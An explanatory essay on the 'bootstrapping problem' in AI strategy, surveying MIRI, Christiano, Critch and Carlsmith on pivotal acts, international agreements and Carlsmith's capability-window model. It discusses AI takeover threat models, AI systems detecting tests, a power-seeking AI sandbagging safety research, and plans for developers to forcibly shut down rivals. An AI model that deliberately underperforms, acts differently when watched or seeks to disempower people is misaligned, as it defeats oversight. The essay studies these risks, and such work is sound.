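# The bootstrapping problem: needing dangerous AI capabilities to leave the period of high AI risk

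## What the bootstrapping problem is

The bootstrapping problem is that the world may need to use a dangerous AI before it has the safeguards to use it safely. Some AI strategists believe that humanity will remain in danger from AI until somebody uses AI to end the danger, and that any AI strong enough to do this would also be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. The name comes from the image of a man lifting himself off the ground by his own bootstraps.

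The problem falls mainly on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and on the governments that may regulate them or start their own projects. They would have to decide how powerful a system to build, when to rely on it and what to use it for. Researchers disagree about almost every step of the reasoning, including whether the danger exists.

### The acute risk period and the safe state

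The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit, used the phrase in a fundraising statement, contrasting this period with a later "stable period" in which people could work out what kind of long-run future they want. MIRI wanted to end the acute risk first because it expected irreversible decisions about the future to go badly wrong if people made them against a deadline.

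The world exits the acute risk period when it reaches a safe state, in which the risk is low and stays low without constant emergency effort. Powerful AI can still exist in a safe state, and no one needs to have settled what a good future looks like. If three companies are holding back dangerous systems by working around the clock, and a fourth might not do the same, the world is still in the acute risk period.

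AI is risky partly because of how developers make it. Engineers use an automated training process to set the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a modern AI system's behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights with any certainty why the system made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) conclude that current training methods do not produce systems that people could trust with the capacity to disempower humanity. They work at MIRI and favour a halt, so they are not neutral on this question.

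The risk also spreads as AI systems take less computation to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips this year would need only about 40 of the same chips in five years. The trend may not hold, but while it does, many more companies will become able to build systems that only a handful can build today.

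The same technology could do much of the work needed to end the risk. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists many examples in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. AI systems could repair insecure software, watch for other AI systems operating without permission, speed up the diagnosis of new diseases and help rival states check that each is keeping an agreement. They could also do the research that makes later AI systems safe, known as automated alignment research. Carlsmith wants this help mainly because AI will also speed up the work of making AI more capable. Safety work done at the pace of human researchers will fall behind unless developers hold back for a long time.

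Some people who accept the danger don't accept AI labour as the remedy. Carlsmith describes a camp that expects AI labour to stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on their own. He places MIRI's current leadership in this camp.

### Two senses of "dangerous"

An AI system can be dangerous because of what people might do with it or because of what it might do itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a system's help in attacking a power grid. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on, similarly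 puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. This includes both people gradually handing over control and AI systems actively undermining it. The bootstrapping problem mostly concerns systems that take control.

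The bootstrapping problem is harder when the system itself might seize control than when the only danger is misuse. A developer can guard against misuse by keeping the system away from people who would abuse it, for example by vetting users, monitoring their requests and protecting the weights from theft. A trustworthy group could then use the system to leave the period of high AI risk while nobody else had access. These measures don't help if the system might seize control, because the trustworthy group would itself be exposed to the danger. The harm may also be worse. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from the misuse of AI tools, whereas it could not recover if AI systems permanently disempowered it.

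Misuse can still keep the world from leaving the acute risk period. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people each own an obedient artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches capable humans across most kinds of mental work. Each owner has a reason to strike before the others do, so the risk period continues even though every system obeys its owner. This conclusion assumes that the first attacker would probably win, which stronger defences could make false. But the scenario does show that making one's own system obey is not enough to reach a safe state.

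### Alignment and passive safety

Alignment is the task of building AI systems that do what their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. It hardly matters for systems that are passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever their goals, such as a chess program. A much more powerful system can be safe only if its developers make it safe and keep it safe.

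The danger threshold lies between the two. It is the level at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, given the countermeasures in place. Countermeasures are the security, monitoring and defences in the wider world that limit what a hostile AI could do, so the threshold depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point by listing what a system might need besides raw capability (autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) and adding the safeguards that people put around it. For example, a system that excels at mathematics may pose little threat if it has no way to act on the outside world, but a great threat if it has money, an internet connection and careless owners.

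Carlsmith places the threshold at the point where AI systems have a way of disempowering humanity with more than a trivial chance of success, and people are relying on them not to use it. Past that point, in his account, people become more exposed as the routes to power multiply and become easier, and as fewer AI systems would need to cooperate.

The threshold matters to engineers because it changes what they can learn from failure. When a passively safe system misbehaves, its developers can work out why, correct it and try again. If a system above the threshold misbehaves badly enough, they may not get a second attempt. Good conduct below the threshold is also weak evidence of good conduct above it, because developers haven't seen how the system behaves when it has a chance to take control. That chance is hard to simulate in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish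 test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Developers do not have to rely on alignment alone. Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence, in which the developer treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions to prevent disaster if training fails to align it. They acknowledge that supervision gets harder the further the system's abilities exceed its supervisors'.

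### An example: securing the world's computers

Suppose a developer wants to use AI to fix the poor security of most of the world's computers. Carlsmith points out that better security would make it much harder for a hostile AI to copy itself off its developer's servers or break into other people's machines for computing power.

An AI system has to find a security flaw before it can repair it, and until the flaw is repaired, the system could use it to break in. A system able to find and repair flaws at banks, hospitals, power grids and AI companies would therefore be able to break into all of them for a while. A weaker system would be less of a threat, but it would leave most of the flaws unrepaired.

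The developer cannot simply leave out the ability to attack. In a September 2021 debate with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued by analogy that training might produce a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but no one can make a system that drives red cars very well and lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. Searching for security holes to fix is about as similar to searching for holes to exploit as driving a red car is to driving a blue one.

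To reduce the danger, the developer could give each copy of the system one program to examine, keep all the copies off the internet and have people check every proposed repair. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is hopeful about this kind of checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Verification would be harder, though, if a repair quietly opened another hole.

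Scher and colleagues also expect that AI systems will be able to carry out attacks before other AI systems have secured all the critical infrastructure. Even securing all of it would not end the period of high AI risk, because another company could still build a dangerous system on its own well-secured computers.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the bootstrapping problem has five steps.

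1. The risk continues until something ends it. Chips and know-how spread, so the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) both cast doubt on this premise, the former because AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work and the latter because it finds only "weak plausibility" for loss of control.

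2. Refraining alone does not end the risk, because others will build dangerous AI. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement a couple of years. They deny the premise only for a halt that covers every country, with limits on training, tracking of AI chips and sanctions against violators.

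3. Ending the risk takes feats beyond present human ability. Yudkowsky's reason is that people could otherwise go and do it now, and he knows of no such act; he has in mind a "pivotal act", one action that decisively improves the odds of survival, typically by stopping others from building unaligned AI. Christiano replies that no single act has to be decisive, since aligned AI systems can lower the risk through many smaller contributions, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes a similar case for many people and institutions acting together.

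4. AI able to perform such feats is past the danger threshold. The skills overlap, as they do in computer security, and a system strong enough to stop every rival developer could probably also overcome its own developer's guards. Christiano denies this on the ground that AI systems will become very useful, for alignment research among other things, before they become catastrophically dangerous.

5. So people must make the AI safe before the exit, when that is hardest. Their methods are then at their least mature, and rivals may be close behind. Christiano grants that the first critical attempt has to succeed but denies that nobody can learn from experiments before it, and Shah and colleagues assume that general capability will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually, so that developers can test their methods as they go.

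In the 2021 conversation, Ngo took a position close to Christiano's but for a different reason. He suggested that AI could help solve alignment well before it developed the kind of thinking that would lead it to decide to take over the world. This claim is about the AI's motives, whereas the danger threshold is about its power. If a system were able to disempower humanity but had no inclination to do so, premise 4 would be true but much of the alarm would be misplaced. The developer would still need a way to know that the system lacked that inclination.

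Premise 4 also applies to every workable exit. An exit's required capability is the level of AI capability at which it becomes achievable, and the premise is that this level is always above the danger threshold. A single workable exit with a required capability below the threshold would disprove the premise, because it would open a usable window between the two levels (Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot").

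Published estimates of the overall danger are judgements rather than measurements, and they vary widely. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined the AI company Anthropic, thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he still gives roughly even odds that things go well if people remain reckless. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad result from AI that outperforms people at every task. Even the finding of weak plausibility comes with a recommendation to keep monitoring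 the capabilities that could make loss of control possible.

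## Choosing an exit and asking what capability it needs

Anyone planning an exit from the acute risk period must choose a safe state to aim for before they can say how powerful an AI they need. A planner who starts with the best available AI and looks for good uses will find many, such as curing cancer or proving famous conjectures, but achieving all of them could still leave the world in that period.

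### Reasoning backwards from a good future

In its 2017 fundraising statement, MIRI worked backward from a good outcome. It asked what the most likely route to that outcome was, then what that route depended on, and continued until it reached something people could start on immediately. This produced a chain of eight links, each dependent on the next.

1. A good long-run outcome for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about what this would look like.
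2. A stable period in which people can find out. Decision-makers might improve their own judgement during this time, and researchers might solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI. Much of the alignment problem can therefore wait until after the exit.
3. An end to the acute risk period, so that people are not deciding against a deadline.
4. A technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought several future technologies might do this, but did not name them.
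5. Task-directed AGI to develop that technology. A task-directed system carries out particular jobs for its operators and has no wider mission. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the risk, and hoped that a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough.
6. A "minimal aligned AGI" to do those tasks.
7. A developer able to build it. This developer would need tight security and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. It would also have to know what problem each part of its system was working on. MIRI did not believe that any project in 2017 met all its conditions.
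8. An early choice of AI designs that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that developers could not align most other designs afterwards without delays of several years.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the chain described the events that would surprise MIRI least if things turned out well. He was correcting readers who had taken it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and its research concerned only the choice of designs at the end of the chain. MIRI also thought less likely routes to a good outcome deserved some resources.

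The first three links in the chain need little defence, but the rest are forecasts. The most important forecast is that ending the risk will take a new technology and that AGI will be the first thing able to supply it. If governments could end the risk by agreement, using inspectors and methods that already exist, nobody would have to build the task-directed AGI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI now recommend an agreement of this kind.

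The later links also look harder to complete than they did in 2017. By MIRI's reasoning, today's trained systems are too opaque, so a developer who wanted to leave the acute risk period through task-directed AGI would now have to switch to a different kind of AI or accept a delay of years. Some researchers think developers can align trained systems without understanding them in such detail. They may be right, but developers would then need another way to tell whether the system is safe to use.

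### What "minimal" means

A minimal aligned AGI is an aligned AGI with the least capability needed for the job. Some readers misunderstood this term too, thinking MIRI was telling developers to do the bare minimum of alignment work and then use the system. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, build in large safety margins, and also keep capability low.

Keeping capability low helps because developers have to align every ability they add, and each one brings new ways to fail. For example, a system that designs equipment for inspecting chip factories doesn't need to be good at persuading people. If its developers can leave that ability out, they have one less danger to guard against.

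A weak system can still be a bad one to rely on. A commenter on *Two clarifications* asked whether developers could leave a known flaw in place and run the system at a scale too small for the flaw to matter. The reply was that a developer who has to rely heavily on this approach for its first AGI is probably in serious trouble. The flawed system would still look for solutions to problems that nobody wants solved, and would fail only because it lacked the hardware, whereas a well-designed system would not look for them. A good plan should also fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than its developers intended.

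That could easily happen, because developers cannot set a system's capability exactly. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises this problem for plans that use AI to build defences against misaligned AI. Such plans need a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people, and it may be difficult to stop there. A planner therefore needs a margin between the required capability and the danger threshold. If the two are close, a training run that goes slightly better than expected will take the system past both.

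Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, frames the search for a minimal system as a search for a task. The task must transform humanity's prospects, and it must be much safer to build an AI for because the AI could do it without being able to do certain others. Google Maps is perfectly safe, but nobody can use it to end the acute risk period. A suitable task is hard to find, according to the entry, because most interesting tasks seem to require general abilities.

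### Four possible exits

Plans for leaving the acute risk period differ in how much they require from AI and from governments. A comment on Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need nobody's permission, while a ruler whom the whole world obeyed would need no AI. Every realistic plan needs some of both abilities, and needs more of one if it has less of the other.

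| Exit | AI capability it needs | How long it lasts | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project stops all the others | Enough to overcome every rival and any state protecting one | As long as the project keeps its lead and keeps enforcing | Very little outside consent |
| States enforce an agreement | Possibly none beyond what exists | Until a state breaks away or training becomes too cheap to detect | Consent or compliance from every state that could host a dangerous project |
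| The world hardens itself against hostile AI | Defensive AI that keeps pace with attackers | As long as defenders keep up | Cooperation from the owners of vulnerable systems |
| Researchers solve alignment for superintelligence | Unknown | Indefinitely, for developers who use the solution | Some way to make every developer use it |

The project that stops all the others needs the most powerful AI. Critch, an AI researcher who opposes the idea, lists four ways a developer might try to stop its rivals: sabotaging their computer systems, destroying their hardware, turning the public and the law against them, or threatening them until they shut down. Some rivals would have advanced AI too, so the developer would need a large lead. One success would not be enough either. If the developer destroyed every AI chip in the world, the chip factories could make more, so it would have to keep destroying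 chips or take control of the factories.

Of the possible exits, an agreement between states requires the least AI capability, although it may be the hardest to obtain. Christiano accepts that keeping everyone from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The agreement would also weaken over time as training came to need less computation. Suppose that a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today and inspectors can find any group of 1,000 or more. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the run will be small enough to escape the inspectors in a little over four years. The states would have to keep tightening the limit or slow the research that reduces the computation needed.

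How capable AI must be to harden the world depends on which defences people want. Critch's example, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters could disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch says the idea would need many more details to be adequate.

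One commenter on that post argued that engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack. These machines use special-purpose hardware, accept very few inputs, run code that nobody can change and have duplicates that check one another's results. If so, people could secure satellites and other critical machines without advanced AI. Another commenter pointed out that a system for detecting rogue AI could not be so simple. It would have to interpret complicated information from many sources and receive regular updates, which would give an attacker ways in. Detection probably requires much more capability than the rest of the immune system.

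Solving alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of mental work, would give the most lasting protection to anyone who used the solution, but no protection against a developer who ignored it. This exit therefore also needs a way to deal with such developers, such as an agreement that makes the solution compulsory, or aligned systems strong enough to contain the unaligned ones.

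Nobody knows what AI capability the research itself needs. Human researchers might be able to do it without AI if they had enough time, and Carlsmith and others hope to speed them up with automated alignment research. Arbital describes an extreme case, in which an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each could do a century of work in under four days. But this AI can build machines out of individual molecules, and most people would consider an AI with that ability well above the danger threshold.

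### Why a delay of a few months fails

An action that stops every dangerous project in the world is not an exit if the projects soon start again. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent a year. The chance of getting through twenty years without one is then 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. Removing all the risk for six months, after which it returns to 10 percent a year, raises that chance only to about 13 percent. Lowering the risk to 0.1 percent a year for all twenty years raises that chance to 98 percent.

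A delay is more valuable if other work can be finished before it ends. Suppose a developer can hold up its rivals for six months, and alignment research would take human researchers three years. The plan can work if AI makes the research at least six times faster. The developer then needs AI for both tasks, so the plan requires whichever capability level is higher. Considering only the AI needed for the delay will make the plan look safer than it is.

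The developer should also expect a forcible delay to work only once, because its rivals would come back with better defences and a strong reason to strike first.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" exists partly to keep people from confusing useful work with an exit. Arbital defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" at first also covered disasters on that scale. Alignment researchers found they lacked a clear term for actions that would secure a good future, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds.

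Arbital warns readers that they will be tempted to stretch the definition, and asks them not to. Its example is a researcher who wants an AI safety grant but would rather write about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step might be true, but the paper would be one small influence among thousands.

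The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains red aces (superintelligences that turn out well) and black aces (ones that turn out badly). Dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that slows the dealer by 1 percent changes very little. A card that raises the chance that the ace is red from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, while one that raises it from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal.

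This definition doesn't require the act to be violent or a single company to carry it out. Arbital lists making people much more intelligent, which might not involve AI, as a possible pivotal act, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. In debate, however, people often use the term more narrowly, to mean that the first developer with a safe AGI uses it to shut down everyone else's projects by force. Critch's objections are to this narrower idea.

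### The argument that no weak AI is enough

In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI weak enough to be passively safe could do anything that would stop other developers from destroying the world a year later. If he is right, there is no usable window for any act of this kind. He made the claim in the list of arguments that Christiano was replying to, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the central passage.

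1. Within a couple of years of one developer being able to destroy the world with AI, several others will be able to do the same, because chips are widespread and methods keep improving.
2. A developer that builds only a weak, safe AI does nothing to stop them.
3. Somebody therefore has to use AI for an act large enough to stop every other developer, and has to do so while few of them have AGI.
4. People cannot perform such an act without AI. The developers they would have to stop do not want to stop, and are about as capable as they are.
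5. So the AI has to do things that its builders could not have worked out for themselves.
6. An AI that can do such things is not passively safe.

The fourth step implies that an AI no more capable than people cannot help them carry out a plan they already understand. If people cannot carry out the plan now, something is stopping them, and the AI will run into the same obstacle.

His usual example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power that a real plan would need, not as a recommendation. He also used it to test other people's proposals, arguing that anyone who claims to know how to align AI should be able to say how they would align a system capable of burning all GPUs. He compared running such a system to running a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain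 the features that prevent a meltdown.

Yudkowsky gives reasons for some of these steps and asserts others. He argues that AI will spread to more developers, and Critch accepts that other projects would eventually build something unsafe if the world let them continue. It follows that a weak AI that leaves the other developers alone does not end the danger.

The reason given for claiming that people cannot act without AI is incomplete, because it assumes that the opposition will not change. Governments already have the power to close data centres and seize chips, but they do not use it because they are not convinced that they should. An AI might change this without being cleverer than its builders, if its behaviour in a public test alarmed enough officials. Nobody could have run that test before the AI existed.

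It also doesn't follow that an AI must be dangerous if it can do a job that people can't. People may be unable to do a job because nobody is clever enough, or because it would take ten million hours of competent work. Reading through all the software that runs a country's hospitals is an example of the second kind. Many copies of a moderately capable AI could do it, although together they might be more dangerous than one copy. Whether they would pass the danger threshold depends on how closely people supervised them and what else they could access. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that useful skills carry over to harmful ones, but this does not show that every useful level of skill is enough to overpower humanity.

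Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and nobody has found one. He adds that there is no reason why one should exist. The failed search is stronger evidence the harder people have looked. Christiano points out that society has put very little total effort into the alignment problem. Even less must have gone into searching for weak but decisive uses of AI.

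Arbital is more cautious about a similar case, an AI confined to proving mathematical theorems that people chose beforehand. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. The AI has almost no way to do harm, but nobody has thought of a way to save the world by learning that those theorems are true. Arbital says that a reader might think of one tomorrow, and that MIRI would then give this kind of AI a high priority. The general claim seems to deserve the same caution, because it rests on an unsuccessful search and a single good idea could overturn it.

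### Many contributions in place of one act

Christiano and Critch mainly dispute the step that calls for a single large act. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could perform one, but concludes that no single institution should attempt it, because any act that transforms the world in one go is so dangerous.

The smaller contributions Christiano has in mind include alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger. Aligned AI systems could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI would have more difficulty gaining money and computing power quickly if other AI systems were already running the profitable businesses and guarding the computers.

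For example, suppose the risk is again an invented 10 percent a year, and each of ten contributions removes a fifth of the remaining risk. One contribution alone raises the chance of getting through twenty years from 12 percent to 19 percent. All ten together raise it to 81 percent, though nobody could credit the result to any single one.

The result depends on the contributions reaching every source of risk. If a quarter of the original risk comes from a reckless developer whom none of the contributions affect, the chance falls to 51 percent. Yudkowsky expects this situation to be normal. As examples of what goes wrong after a weak act, he describes a large company's AI laboratory that carries on regardless and an open-source group that catches up a year later.

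Christiano also doubts that a developer could stop the others by force. An AI company strong enough to restrict the world's computers could also impose any political order it liked. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he expects them to respond much more effectively than Yudkowsky supposes. He admits that achieving the same restrictions through politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival is. He says that anyone who prefers force must be extremely confident about how governments will behave.

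### The harm in planning to act alone

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that a plan to shut down other projects does damage long before anyone can carry it out. The developer has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' property, and such people will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or to trust one another as the team grows. Staff leave and talk, so rival companies learn of the plan and have reason to fear for their safety and race for the same power. If the team eventually gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody can stop the team.

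Critch also argues that the reasoning behind such plans wrongly assumes a developer must do everything itself. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project will eventually appear if the world allows other projects to continue. But he thinks it doesn't follow that the first developer with a safe AGI should use it to destroy the others' hardware. The developer will probably build other surprising systems before AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

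He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use these tools. He would rather have several states and companies each put one part of the system in place. This would be slower and take a lot of coordination, but the world would not change all at once, and no single group would appear to be about to take over.

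One commenter on Critch's post thought that most supporters of pivotal acts had made no logical mistake and were just more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way of making the United Nations care. In another exchange about the post, a critic replied that the harm done by intending a pivotal act does not settle the matter, because the right strategy depends on whether aiming for a unilateral act would achieve more than the alternatives.

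### Whether a shared process hides the same force

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked Critch what "way more secure" meant and whether rewriting the world's software would take superhuman AI. He also asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening. A plan can sound gentler because its author has left out the frightening parts, and readers can't tell whether it is gentler until the author includes them.

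Other commenters found similar gaps. One asked how the emitters would tell a rogue AI from human hackers or a government spy agency, and what would happen if a system in the United States detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Another suggested that neither Critch nor Yudkowsky could currently name a strategy that would transform humanity's prospects using only ideas politically acceptable today.

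These questions seriously weaken the case for the immune system as a plan. Critch deliberately set aside whether it would be enough so that he could discuss how people might bring it about, but a planner has to consider whether it would be enough. If detecting rogue AI everywhere requires AI past the danger threshold, dividing the work among twenty governments does not lower the capability required.

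The questions are less of a problem for his point about who should act. Coercion by governments under a public agreement differs from coercion by a company acting in secret, even if both use the same machinery. Other countries can see government coercion coming and negotiate over it, so they have less reason to panic. It may also need less capable AI, because a state can send inspectors to a data centre on its own territory, whereas a company would have to overcome that state first. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that some states will refuse to take part, and that the rest will then need a way to compel them.

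### What each side would have to show

To show that every exit of this kind needs dangerous AI, Yudkowsky's side would need a general reason why AI below the danger threshold cannot stop the other developers, not just a failed search for a plan that uses such AI. That reason would have to cover plans that many institutions share and plans that work by changing governments' minds. Anyone who then favoured a unilateral act would also have to show that a developer could align the system it used and keep governments from intervening before it was ready. Yudkowsky himself thinks developers are not on course to align such a system.

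Christiano and Critch would need to name the specific contributions, estimate the AI capability each requires, and show that together they are enough to bring the world to a safe state before somebody builds an unaligned system that could take over. They would also have to say what happens to the least cooperative developer in the least cooperative country. Demonstrating a dangerous AI to officials would help only if the officials then imposed limits that also bound the developers whom the demonstration had failed to persuade.

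## Finding out whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree partly about whether AI will become useful enough to end the period of high risk before it becomes dangerous. If it will, planners need to know how much time they will have between the two points. Nobody has measured how capable AI must be to reach either point, so planners have to rely on simple models and on what AI systems have done in tests and accidents.

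### Carlsmith's model

In an earlier essay in his series, Carlsmith places all AI systems on a single scale of capability, which covers both what a system can do and what access people give it. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely, and the developer has to keep the frontier inside that range.

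He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces have slime on them that releases poison gas if anything touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, but only a weak torch for finding it. The heat lamp represents safety research, the torch represents estimating the risk, and the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear represents capability restraint.

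The safety range can extend past the danger threshold, into a region where people are safe only if AI systems choose not to disempower them. Carlsmith calls this region the "spicy zone". A developer can work there safely if it has learned to control its systems' motivations, but mistakes there are much more frightening.

Carlsmith expects that developers will eventually have to leave the usable window if they build superintelligence, because guarding against plans that no human could think of requires superhuman supervision. While in the window, they could learn how to leave it safely or arrange for nobody to build superintelligence yet.

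Carlsmith suggests that if a developer can delay only for a limited time, the window may be the best time to do so, because AI can then make good use of the delay. He doesn't consider this decisive, since delaying earlier would give companies and governments practice at holding back, and people have good reason to distrust a developer that rushes toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment.

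### How the window can fail

By the time AI can greatly improve humanity's chances, it may also be able to take over despite whatever countermeasures people have in place. Carlsmith notes that AI could even become able to disempower humanity before it is much help in preventing that.

A window may also exist but close too soon. AI systems inside it can probably speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so progress may be fastest just when a developer wants to stay in the window. Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate this research well before it can do useful safety work, in which case the acceleration would start before the window opened.

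Even if the window lasts long enough, it may be wasted because people can't get the useful work out of the AI. If supervisors can't tell sound safety research from research that only looks sound, they can't train a system to produce the sound kind. A power-seeking system might also do its safety work badly on purpose while doing everything else well. Carlsmith also mentions that developers may not be able to tell when they are in the window.

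### How long the window lasts

A simple formula gives the width of the window:

W = D(k) − U

U is the required capability, k stands for the countermeasures, and D(k) is the danger threshold given those countermeasures. If W is zero or negative, there is no window. Otherwise, the window lasts for W divided by the rate at which AI capability is rising.

Suppose that U is 100 points and D(k) is 130, both invented numbers, and that AI capabilities rise by 15 points a year. That speed is roughly the recent rate of progress on an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI, though nobody knows where either threshold would fall on that index.

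| Case | Width in points | Points gained per year | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 30 | 15 | 2 years |
| Progress at triple speed | 30 | 45 | 8 months |
| Better countermeasures, normal progress | 40 | 15 | 2 years 8 months |
| Better countermeasures, triple speed | 40 | 45 | Nearly 11 months |
| Useful work hard to draw out, normal progress | 10 | 15 | 8 months |

Improving countermeasures by ten points adds eight months at the normal rate of AI progress, but less than three at triple that rate. Slowing AI progress therefore means that every improvement in security adds more time. In the last row, the AI has the ability it needs at 100 points, but its supervisors cannot get good work out of it until 120.

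Countermeasures can also keep improving while the window is open. If defenders raise the danger threshold by 5 points a year while AI gains 15, the gap closes at 10 points a year and the window lasts three years instead of two. If the threshold rises as fast as AI capabilities do, the window never closes. If AI improved three times as fast, however, the same 5 points a year would lengthen the window only from eight months to nine.

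The threshold can also fall. If a company gave its AI agents more access and less supervision, and this lowered D(k) by 30 points, the window would disappear even if nobody trained a new model.

These figures also assume that the planner knows both thresholds and that capability rises smoothly. If each threshold could be 10 points higher or lower than estimated, the window could be anywhere from 10 to 50 points wide, and at the normal rate it would last between eight months and more than three years. Capability also tends to rise in jumps, because developers train new models in separate runs. A single run that took a developer from 99 points to 134 would skip the whole window.

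### What a single scale leaves out

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted the model's single scale as a reasonable simplification but criticised its safety range as ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or the most capable one it could safely deploy given how well its staff actually work together. He thought the difference could be very big, since no company of more than about ten people does everything right in a new field.

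He also asked whose frontier and whose safety range the model describes, since one careful company is not enough. The model also leaves out who estimates the risk and how the estimate reaches decision-makers. He thought Carlsmith should have sorted the ways that using AI for safety could actually fail, rather than the worries people express about it.

Carlsmith answered that every model trades subtlety for simplicity, and that he had tried more complicated versions and decided against them. He had already listed many of these omissions in the earlier essay, including the number of developers and the different dimensions of capability. He still found it natural to think that risk grows with capability and that safety has to keep up. He asked Wentworth what important consideration the simplification had missed, or what mistake it had led to.

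Carlsmith's defence works for the advice he draws from the model, which is that developers should stay out of dangerous regions, however many dimensions those regions have. The defence works less well for estimating how long the window lasts, because a single number for capability can give the wrong answer.

To see why, suppose we score AI systems on only two abilities, alignment research and computer attack, and a system becomes useful at 100 points in research and dangerous at 130 points in attack. A system that scores 90 in research and 140 in attack averages 115, which is inside the window between 100 and 130, but it is dangerous and not useful enough. Another that scores 120 in research and 60 in attack averages 90, which is below the window, although it is both useful and safe.

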